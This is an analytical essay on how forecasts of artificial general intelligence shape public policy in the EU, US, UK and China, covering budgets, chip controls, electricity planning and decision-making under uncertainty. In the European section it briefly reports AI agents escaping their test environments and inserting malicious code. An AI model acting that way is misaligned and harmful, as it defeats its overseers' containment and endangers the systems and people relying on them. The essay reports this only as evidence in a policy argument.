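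That argument hardly depends on when AI will reason like a person. A forecast that moves by 24 years within about five years shows how little planners know, even if the new date is also wrong. Even if AI had made no progress, a pandemic and a war would still be good reasons to keep money in reserve. Von der Leyen went on to say that it was "simply impossible" to know where innovation would lead by the end of the next budget, which is in tension with a confident forecast for the following year.

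In July 2025 the Commission proposed a €2 trillion budget for 2028 to 2034. Von der Leyen called it "more flexible" in *Statement by President von der Leyen on the next long-term EU budget*. Euronews' *Von der Leyen launches hugely increased €2 trillion EU budget* (2025) described the flexibility as a way to cope with unforeseen crises. The AI forecast helped defend this change, but nothing published suggests the Commission would have proposed a different budget without it.

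### Europe's gigafactories

The European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025), a spending plan published six weeks before the speech, refers to AGI more directly. It says the next generation of models is expected to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)", which it describes as matching human capabilities, and concludes that Europe needs far more computing power. The best of Europe's existing public AI supercomputers had up to 25,000 advanced processors, and each new "AI gigafactory" would have more than 100,000.

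The Commission wanted to mobilise €20 billion for up to five of these sites, or about €4 billion each. Governments would contribute grants and guarantees, and private partners would pay the rest. Taxpayers would therefore pay less than the full €20 billion, but the guarantees would cost them most if a project failed because demand for its computing power fell short.

This is better evidence of influence than the budget speech, because the expected leap is part of the reasoning for the size of the sites. But von der Leyen had already announced the €20 billion in February, and the plan also cites competitiveness, scientific research and independence from foreign suppliers. The Commission gave no year for AGI, and a near date would have weakened its case. The formal call for bids was not due until the end of 2025, with construction to follow, so AGI in 2027 would probably have arrived before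 most of the gigafactories. The plan makes more sense as a bet that large-scale computing will be valuable for a decade or more.

Critics see the plan as public policy built on speculation. In *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, Shrishak and Birhane (2025) trace the plan's language to American technology executives. They also point to spending on the Commission's own generative AI project, GPT@EC, which will cost about €7 million over three years. It runs on cloud contracts with Amazon and Microsoft, for which the Commission paid almost €200 million between 2020 and 2024. These figures only weakly support the criticism, because €7 million is tiny compared with the cost of the gigafactories, and the cloud contracts began before anyone in Brussels expected human reasoning from AI by 2026.

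By September 2026 von der Leyen had changed her position. A year earlier she had called European AI essential to the continent's independence. Soares and Jahangir (2026) report in *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech Ambitions* that she told the European Parliament Europe does not have to develop frontier technology to get the most value from it. She also wanted to "pace the frontier", a phrase from the open letter that more than 1,200 employees of AI companies had signed in July, according to Fortune (2026).

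Von der Leyen again relied on company leaders. According to Soares and Jahangir, she said that the heads of the leading AI companies wanted to slow work on self-improving models, and that if the people building the technology were clear, Europe should be too. Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute complained that she had copied Amodei's rhetoric almost wholesale. But the evidence was stronger this time, because executives who ask for a slowdown are less obviously promoting their products, even if a leading company may gain from one. Von der Leyen also cited events that did not depend on forecasts, including AI agents that had escaped their test environments and inserted malicious code.

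The resulting measure was modest. The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026) promises to bring the main laboratories together to discuss how Europe can "support ongoing industry efforts". Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, told Soares and Jahangir that Brussels still had no clear red lines and no answer for what it would do if nobody could show that a system was under human control.

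### The race with China in American policy

American officials have cited a race with China far more often than a date for AGI. The clearest exception came in November 2024, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AGI first. Congress took a much smaller step in its defence policy act for fiscal 2026, which required the Pentagon to set up a committee to study advanced AI, including AGI.

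The larger measures rest mainly on other reasons.

| Measure | What it does | Main reason officials gave |
|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls, October 2022 | Restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China | China's military modernisation and human rights abuses |
| Order on data centre permits, July 2025 | Speeds up federal approval of large sites | American technological dominance |
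| Genesis Mission, November 2025 | Links national laboratories' data and computers to use AI in science | Faster discovery and a race for technological dominance |
| Order on state AI laws, December 2025 | Directs the federal government to challenge some state laws | National leadership and a single set of rules |
| Order on advanced AI, June 2026 | Offers developers voluntary government testing | Models' ability to find and exploit software flaws |

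The first chip controls came out almost two months before ChatGPT, so the companies' later dates for AGI cannot have caused them. Those dates did become a reason to keep and tighten the controls. In January 2025 Amodei argued that AI smarter than almost all humans would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027, and that controls on chips would decide whether China had it too. The argument is coherent, because a temporary lead in chips matters most if the decisive years are close. But in December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200, one of its more powerful chips, to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25% of the proceeds. A government convinced that chips would soon decide a race to AGI would be unlikely to allow those sales. Supporters replied that the sales would keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology, which is a sensible aim in a long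 commercial contest but risky if the race to AGI is short.

The permits order accompanied *America's AI Action Plan*. New Space Economy (2026) lists the plan's three aims as faster innovation, domestic infrastructure and international leadership. None of these aims depends on AGI. Companies were already waiting years for power connections, so a government that expected only better chatbots could still want to shorten the wait.

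Of all these actions, the attempts to override state laws are the least consistent with expecting AGI soon. In the summer of 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed stopping states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, and the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. If AGI was likely within five years, the ban would have restricted states before, during and after its arrival. The December order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), relied on the claim that American leadership would promote security and "dominance across many domains". The Justice Department later joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI against Colorado, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). Colorado's law deals with discrimination by algorithms that companies already use, for example in hiring. One can favour a single national rulebook for such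 systems because fifty sets of rules are expensive to follow, whether or not countries are racing to develop AI.

Supporters cite the race with China in most of these arguments because it makes the arguments harder to oppose. The race may well be real, but it can justify the same policy whether AGI is two years away or 30. A policy defended this way is therefore weak evidence of when its supporters expect AGI.

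### The June 2026 order

Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI on June 2, 2026, after months of debate inside his administration about models' cyber capabilities (A&O Shearman, *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*, 2026). He had called off a signing in May, reportedly after several technology executives objected. The version he signed was narrower, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026).

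The text, published in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), works as follows:

1. Agencies develop a classified test of what AI models can do in cyberattack and defence.
2. The head of the National Security Agency, after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
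4. The developer and the government together choose partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get early access so that they can strengthen their defences.

The order does not mention AGI or give a date for it. A test result triggers its rules, so they would apply even to a model that was very good at hacking but poor at everything else. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives similar background, citing new models' ability to find unknown vulnerabilities and write working attacks with little human help. There was recent evidence of this in April, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat a small, weakly defended test network run by the UK AI Security Institute, as the institute recalled in December 2026.

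Officials also expected the abilities to grow, or they would have had little reason to set up a permanent testing process. But they were extrapolating from a capability they had already seen, and the order would still be useful if progress stopped.

### The ban on foreign access to Anthropic's models

The government went much further ten days later, on June 12, when the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The letter required a licence to give any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees, access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which had been released only days before. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented because export controls had not previously covered AI models and access to them in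 this way.

Anthropic switched both models off for everybody because it could not reliably identify users' nationalities, SiliconANGLE (2026) explains. Anthropic said the order resulted from a misunderstanding. The department let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again two weeks later, according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026), and withdrew the controls completely on June 30. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that Anthropic had added safeguards by then.

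The government did not publish the letter, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) points out, so outsiders cannot be certain of the motive. Officials' actions suggest they were worried about these two models in particular. They acted days after the launch, named the models and relented within 18 days, once the safeguards had changed. New safeguards might settle a concern about misuse, but would not change a forecast that AGI will arrive in 2028.

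Trump's June 2 order disclaimed mandatory licensing of AI models, but the disclaimer applies only to the section on voluntary testing, and another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers. The Commerce Department used one of those powers, so it did not break the order, but Anthropic still needed the government's permission to offer a product. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reported in October that OpenAI had also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and published an analysis that called the result a licensing system in practice.

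Developers cannot easily predict how the government will treat them under that system. The White House finalised the voluntary testing framework in August without releasing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing to release it. Governments that act on demonstrated capabilities avoid arguments about dates, but they may have to act in a hurry, after customers already have the model.

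### Britain and China

Britain's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* of January 2025 uses a forecast more openly than any of the American measures. Matt Clifford, the technology investor who wrote it for the government, said that the computing power used to train leading models had grown 10,000-fold in five years and would probably grow at a similar rate until 2029. If progress continued, he expected AI to be a dominant factor in economic performance and national security by then. He recommended that the state expand its research computing at least twentyfold by 2030, and the government agreed.

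In Britain, the forecast preceded the spending, appears in the planning document and covers the same period. That makes it a plausible cause of the spending, although ministers also wanted economic growth and more computing for universities. The forecast is also conditional and concerns AI's importance, so someone could accept it while doubting that AGI will arrive before 2040. Britain also pays its AI Security Institute to test what models can already do.

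In April 2023, China's Politburo, the Communist Party's top policymaking body, called for attention to developing AGI and preventing risks. But the government's dated targets mostly concern how widely AI is used. In its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025, the State Council, China's cabinet, aimed for smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030.

China's 2017 AI development plan also set 2030 as the deadline for becoming a world-leading centre of AI innovation. Officials chose that date years before ChatGPT, so it is not evidence that they share Silicon Valley's timelines. Published evidence suggests that the Chinese state is putting most of its effort into spreading AI through the economy, though it could have a secret AGI programme, and some Chinese companies, such as DeepSeek, openly pursue AGI. American officials who justify a measure by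 citing a race to AGI are assuming that China is also trying to get there first.

### Electricity planned for AI

Power planners work from companies' requests to connect data centres, and companies base those requests on their own expectations about AI. The planners rarely have a view on AGI themselves. A forecast of AGI can therefore influence a decision about a gas plant even if nobody at the electricity company has heard of the forecast.

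The range of expected demand is very wide. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which belongs to the US Department of Energy, estimated in December 2024 that data centres of all kinds had used 4.4% of American electricity in 2023 and would use between 6.7% and 12% in 2028. In absolute terms that is 325 to 580 terawatt-hours a year. The gap between the two figures is equal to the output of about 29 large nuclear reactors running without a break:

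(580 − 325) TWh / 8,760 hours ≈ 29 GW

Electricity customers can start paying for forecast demand before it exists. PJM, which runs the grid for 67 million people in the eastern United States, holds auctions in which power stations offer to be available in a future year. The price for the year from June 2025 was about $270 per megawatt-day, up from $29 the year before. PJM's independent market monitor calculated that existing and expected data centres added $9.3 billion to the total cost, or about $140 for each person in the region, although businesses pay part of it. Power station closures and changes to the auction rules also raised the price, but the monitor's figure is good evidence that expected demand for AI has already affected bills.

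Many of the requests are speculative, because a developer can ask several electricity companies for the same connection and build wherever one first agrees. In Ohio, the regulator required large new data centres served by AEP Ohio, from July 2025, to pay for at least 85% of the power they had reserved, for up to 12 years, whether or not they used it. Requests then fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13. Some developers may have moved to other states, but a planner who relied on the original figure might have built more than twice the capacity that developers were willing to pay for.

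### Climate targets

Data centres used 22% of Ireland's electricity in 2024 and 48% of the Dublin area's in 2023, according to Shrishak and Birhane. Ireland's Environmental Protection Agency has warned that the country is not on track to meet its 2030 emissions target. Most of these data centres were built for ordinary cloud computing rather than in response to AGI forecasts, but they show how hard it is to combine rapid growth in data centres with a climate target. The EU now wants to triple its data centre capacity within five to seven years. Von der Leyen insists that Europe will keep its climate targets, which will require enough additional clean power to run the new data centres.

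The US government has used AI's expected electricity demand to argue for keeping coal plants open. In May 2025, days before the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan was due to close, the Department of Energy ordered it to stay open, and it has since renewed the order. The department cited a risk of power shortages, and in July it published a study that assumed 50 gigawatts of extra demand from data centres by 2030. But Trump had promised to protect coal since his first campaign in 2016, when few politicians were thinking about AI. Expected demand made an existing policy easier to defend, and a lower forecast probably would not have reversed it.

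Companies have also moved further from their own emissions targets. Google aims for net-zero emissions by 2030, but it reported that its emissions rose 48% between 2019 and 2023, partly because of data centres.

### Local tax relief, and who pays if demand falls short

Many American states exempt data centres from sales tax on their equipment. The exemptions first applied to modest server halls, but AI chips cost far more and owners replace them every few years, so states now forgo much more revenue under the same rule. Virginia's legislative auditors put the cost of its exemption at $928 million in fiscal 2023. Texas raised its cost estimate for fiscal 2025 from $130 million to $1 billion in less than two years, according to the watchdog group Good Jobs First.

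Competition between states, rather than AGI forecasts, led to these exemptions, some of which are more than 15 years old. That competition also makes them hard to repeal. The AI boom has increased their cost to states, but some local governments benefit from it because they tax data centres' property even where the state gives up its sales tax. Virginia's auditors found that data centres provided up to 31% of local revenue in the places where they are concentrated. A county that pays its teachers with that money is exposed to the AI market, because its tax revenue falls when the equipment loses value.

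If the demand does not come, private investors lose first, but electricity customers may be next. A power plant or transmission line lasts for decades, and the contract with a data centre is usually shorter. Take a plant that costs $3 billion, which the electricity company plans to recover in equal parts over 30 years. If the data centre pays the full cost for 12 years and then leaves, 18 years' worth remains:

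$3 billion × 18 / 30 = $1.8 billion

If no other large customer takes over the supply, the regulator has to divide the $1.8 billion, plus interest, between the electricity company's shareholders and its remaining customers. Rules like Ohio's only reduce the loss, because the minimum payments end long before the plant closes. A deposit or a guarantee from the parent company would help if the data centre's owner went bankrupt during the contract. States could also cap their tax exemptions or tie them to how long a site operates, which would leave more of the cost of a wrong forecast with the companies that made it.

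## How should decisions be made when the date is uncertain?

Electricity planners, budget officials and AI companies have to make decisions before forecasters agree on a date for AGI. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord compares them to a mayor who hears that the volcano next to the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year. The mayor can't act as if it won't erupt just because that is more likely.

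Ord advises people to plan for the whole range of plausible dates. He uses Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast, as of early 2026, of when AI will match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo gave this a 28% chance in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. A government that prepared only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of preparing for the wrong one. Kokotajlo has since moved his dates earlier, but any forecast this wide raises the same problem.

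### Is it worse to prepare too late than too early?

Many people argue that governments should prepare for early AGI because preparing too late would be much worse than preparing too soon. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on how AI might compress a century of technological progress into a decade, compares preparation to home insurance, which has to be bought before a fire starts. Much of the preparation is cheap, so a government loses little if the rapid progress never comes.

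Sarma and colleagues compare the consequences of preparing too late and too early. If AGI arrives in the early 2030s and governments are unprepared, companies could deploy dangerous systems without safeguards, and regulators might respond chaotically. If governments prepare in the 2020s and AGI doesn't arrive until 2050, they will have paid early for testing facilities and technical staff that are useful anyway.

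The comparison with insurance is imperfect because insurers know roughly how many houses burn down each year, while nobody has comparable records for AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that estimates of AI risk are based on neither similar past events nor a precise model, so they often differ by orders of magnitude. This is a good reason to distrust exact figures for expected damage. But a government that refuses to estimate the risk still has to choose, and if it does nothing, it is acting as if the risk were low. It can instead work out how likely early AGI would have to be to change its decision, then judge whether the evidence suggests the probability is higher or lower than that.

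Sarma and colleagues also give the case against the asymmetry argument. Money and staff devoted to a speculative danger are not available for present problems. Large companies can comply with premature rules more easily than startups, and such rules may restrict open-source development, block defensive uses of AI and discourage research. Nobody can count the inventions that researchers never attempted, so these losses are easier to overlook than a disaster with an obvious cause.

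Badly chosen restrictions can also last for years. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. But doing too little can also cause harm. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that government action on cybersecurity could plausibly have reduced the harm in the internet's early years, when 15-year-olds could take down major websites.

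Taken alone, the asymmetry argument can justify any amount of spending, because spending a little more might always prevent a catastrophe. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) comes close to this position. It proposes that governments avoid heavy regulation for now but spend an "almost unlimited amount of money" on building the ability to regulate later. It argues that even a measure with a 95% chance of being useless is worth its cost if it has a 5% chance of improving the outcome of the most important invention in history.

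That reasoning doesn't help a government choose between measures. Suppose AGI puts $1 trillion at risk, and a $10 billion programme lowers the chance of losing it by two percentage points. The programme saves $20 billion on average, so it is worth the money. If it lowers the chance by only half a point, it saves $5 billion on average, half its cost, even though it might still help. Winter and Bullock's budget is harder to defend than the measures they recommend, most of which are cheap.

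### Which measures are worth taking on any timeline?

Sarma and colleagues suggest looking for measures that work reasonably well whenever AGI arrives. These include hiring technical experts, testing AI systems, tracking their capabilities and setting up forums for international cooperation. A government could use all of them whether AGI came in 2030 or 2050, and even if it came through a method nobody has invented yet.

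People with very different expectations support such measures. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to change the economy slowly, recommend more technical expertise in government, early-warning systems and protection for whistleblowers. Winter and Bullock, who start from a real possibility that AI will transform society within ten years, recommend much the same. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly recommends that the United States prioritise measures that avoid strategic disaster whatever course AGI takes. This agreement is good evidence that the measures do not depend on a date, although it doesn't show that they work.

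Some would also place little burden on companies. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to email the government every few months. Writing the reports would take more work than sending them, but the companies already run most of the tests the reports would cover.

Other measures make sense only on some timelines, such as strict near-term safety requirements if AGI is close, or leaving workers to adjust gradually if it isn't. Promoting competition and open models is a good policy if AI is a normal technology, but Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that it might make a superintelligence harder to control.

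Some work can wait until AI can help with it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of searching for new drugs by hand. If AI soon makes drug discovery much faster, extra effort today will help patients only until then. The paper recommends working early on problems that will arise before AI can help solve them, such as people using AI to seize power.

Slow projects can still be worth starting when transformative AI might arrive before they have much effect. Ord estimates that a book needs about five years to have a real impact, and he gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving sooner. If early arrival would make the book worthless, the book still keeps 80% of its expected value. It is therefore a better choice than a quick project if it would do more than 1.25 times as much good when AI does not arrive early. If the chance of early arrival were 40%, the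 book would have to do more than 1.67 times as much good.

### What should trigger a response?

A government can delay measures that depend on a timeline until it has better evidence. Sarma and colleagues argue that the right evidence depends on the policy.

| Policy | What should prompt action | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Tests showing that a system has a dangerous capability | The danger can begin before the system goes on sale |
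| Labour and education | Observed changes in jobs, wages and productivity | Officials can measure the effects and adjust their response |
| Research, training and infrastructure | Nothing; support continues regardless of timelines | Results take years, and stopping and restarting is expensive |

Even a policy that waits for evidence needs preparation. Governments may need years to pass the laws and find the money for better unemployment insurance and retraining. If they start only when people lose their jobs, the help will come too late for many of those workers. If AI replaced a broad range of office workers at once, retraining might not be enough, because there might be no comparable jobs for them.

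Sarma and colleagues name two developments that should make planners reconsider long timelines: AI completing software projects of several weeks by itself, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also suggests a 50% threshold, for the labour of machine learning researchers. The rapid rise in the share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads suggests that AI could approach such a threshold quickly. Because leading research is different from automating it, planners would have to define the threshold carefully and decide who measures it.

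A poorly chosen threshold can quickly become obsolete. Winter and Bullock give the example of SB 1047, a California bill passed in 2024 and then vetoed, which would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base model behind one of the best reasoning models. That figure leaves out earlier experiments, but the gap is still large. Winter and Bullock would let a regulator update such definitions without a new law.

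Sarma and colleagues warn against "trip wires" that automatically trigger a response. AI has already passed professional exams and beaten benchmarks that their designers expected to last for years, but no single result changed policy dramatically. Officials also can't know in advance which response will suit the circumstances. A trigger could instead require the government to review its policy within, say, 60 days and publish its decision. This would leave officials free to choose a response but make it harder to ignore the evidence.

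The trigger also has to come early enough to leave time to prepare. Suppose a government needs two years to set up a testing body and wants it ready when AI can do tasks that take a person a work-year, or 2,000 hours. If AI's time horizon doubles every four months, it grows 64-fold in two years, so the government has to start when the horizon is about 31 hours. If it doubles every seven months, the government can wait until the horizon is about 186 hours. The best models had passed 16 hours by September 2026, so on the faster trend the government would have to start by early 2027 at the latest.

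### A worked example

Suppose a government can wait, spend $10 billion on the capacity to test AI systems, or spend $100 billion on new institutions and strict rules that it cannot undo. The table adds this spending to the damage that AGI would still do. All figures are invented and in billions of dollars.

| Choice | AGI in 2029 | AGI in 2035 | AGI after 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 600 | 80 | 0 |
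| Build testing capacity | 310 | 30 | 10 |
| Launch the large programme | 150 | 100 | 100 |

If AGI arrives in 2029, for example, a government that built testing capacity will have spent $10 billion and will still face $300 billion of damage. A government that waits still has plenty of time to prepare if AGI arrives after 2045.

To find the expected cost of a choice, the government multiplies each cost by the probability of that date and adds the results. If 2029 has a 10% chance and the later dates share the rest equally, the expected cost of building testing capacity is:

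0.10 × 310 + 0.45 × 30 + 0.45 × 10 = 49

Regret is how much more a choice costs than the best choice would have cost, given the date AGI arrives. If the government waits and AGI arrives in 2029, it pays 600 when it could have paid 150, so its regret is 450.

| Choice | Expected cost with a 10% chance of 2029 | Expected cost with a 40% chance of 2029 | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 96 | 264 | 450 |
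| Build testing capacity | 49 | 136 | 160 |
| Launch the large programme | 105 | 120 | 100 |

Testing capacity has by far the lowest expected cost if the chance of AGI in 2029 is 10%, but the large programme has the lowest if the chance is 40%. The choice changes when the probability reaches one-third, so the government only needs to judge whether the chance is above or below that. Waiting has the lowest expected cost only if AGI has more than an 83% chance of arriving after 2045.

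Changes in forecasts matter for the same reason. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports that several participants in a discussion said shorter expert timelines strengthened the case for early planning. In this example, a rise from 10% to 30% would greatly increase the expected loss from waiting, but it would not yet justify the large programme.

Minimising worst-case regret favours the large programme at either probability, because the calculation ignores how likely each date is. It would do so even if AGI had a one-in-a-million chance of arriving in 2029. A government that relies on the asymmetry argument alone, considering only its worst possible mistake, may therefore spend enormous sums preparing for an event that will almost certainly not happen.

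The result also depends on costs that are easy to overlook. If badly designed rules did another $40 billion of harm regardless of when AGI arrived, the large programme would be the better choice only when the probability of AGI arriving in 2029 was above 50%. Even at 40%, testing capacity would have the lowest expected cost. It would also have the lowest worst-case regret, at 120 compared with 140 for the programme.

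### When does waiting keep options open?

The government doesn't have to make the whole decision at once. It could build testing capacity now and launch the large programme a year later if tests show that AGI is close. Suppose the late start means that AGI in 2029 does $120 billion of damage instead of $50 billion. The total cost for that date is then $230 billion, including $110 billion of spending. If AGI comes later, the government never launches the programme and pays only what testing capacity alone would have cost. With a 40% chance of 2029, the expected cost is:

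0.4 × 230 + 0.3 × 30 + 0.3 × 10 = 104

This is $16 billion less than launching the programme immediately, because the government avoids an expensive mistake if AGI arrives late. But if the tests gave enough warning only half the time, the expected cost would rise to $120 billion, the same as for an immediate launch. The saving would also disappear if a year's delay left $160 billion of damage instead of $120 billion.

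Waiting without preparing can remove the option to act later. Winter and Bullock note that governments need years to recruit scarce experts, set up secure testing and design flexible legal powers. Ord says the uncertainty will probably last until AI is already transforming the world, when only hasty responses will still be possible.

Some agreements are also possible only while nobody knows who will benefit. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that the United States and China might both prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of controlling everything. They could therefore agree now that whoever develops superintelligence first will share the benefits. Once one country has it, that country would no longer have a reason to agree. Even a deal made now would be very hard to enforce.

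Acting can remove options too, because governments struggle to abandon regulations once they are in place. Kapoor and Narayanan want stronger justification for measures that restrict people before there is evidence of harm, burden those who are not responsible for it, or bypass normal lawmaking. A government can reduce the risk of getting stuck with a bad law or programme by giving the law an end date or building the programme in stages. An end date is less useful if companies have already spent heavily to comply, since they may then want to keep rules that hold back new competitors.

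### Six questions to ask about a promise

A government or investor should question a dated promise before relying on it. OpenAI's target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 is a good example because it has a deadline and OpenAI has already reported on progress toward it.

1. **Which milestone?** Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, describes a system that could carry out original research from start to finish. The looser description that OpenAI gave in September 2026 keeps the system under human supervision. Anyone relying on the promise should assume the weaker version.
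2. **Who measures it?** OpenAI judged for itself that it had built a research intern, and calls its measurement methods preliminary. It also thinks the law should require AI companies to track their progress publicly. This would make the 2028 claim easier to check, especially if outsiders could examine the data.
3. **What is the probability?** OpenAI has not given one. Altman called the target "plausible" in 2025, as Engadget reported, and the company now says it is making "strong progress". Neither statement distinguishes a 30% chance from an 80% chance.
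4. **Who gains if people believe it?** OpenAI does, because it needs money for computing power. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* reports the target together with a $1.4 trillion computing plan. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that a near date also helps companies ask for light regulation, but OpenAI is asking for at least one new legal requirement.
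5. **Who pays if it is wrong?** OpenAI's investors and lenders would probably lose money, and so might suppliers that had built data centres for it. OpenAI would not owe anyone compensation just for missing the target. A government that had put off hiring its own researchers because it expected automated ones would have to bear that cost itself.
6. **What would change the speaker's mind?** OpenAI has named safety as a reason to slow down, but its September 2026 announcement does not say what research results would make it give up the 2028 date.

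OpenAI could answer the last question by setting an interim test. For example, it could say how much less human help its agents should need by March 2027, and publish their success rate on tasks that take several days. Until it does, the target gives a government good reason to prepare its own tests of automated research, but little reason to make plans that work only if the system exists by March 2028.
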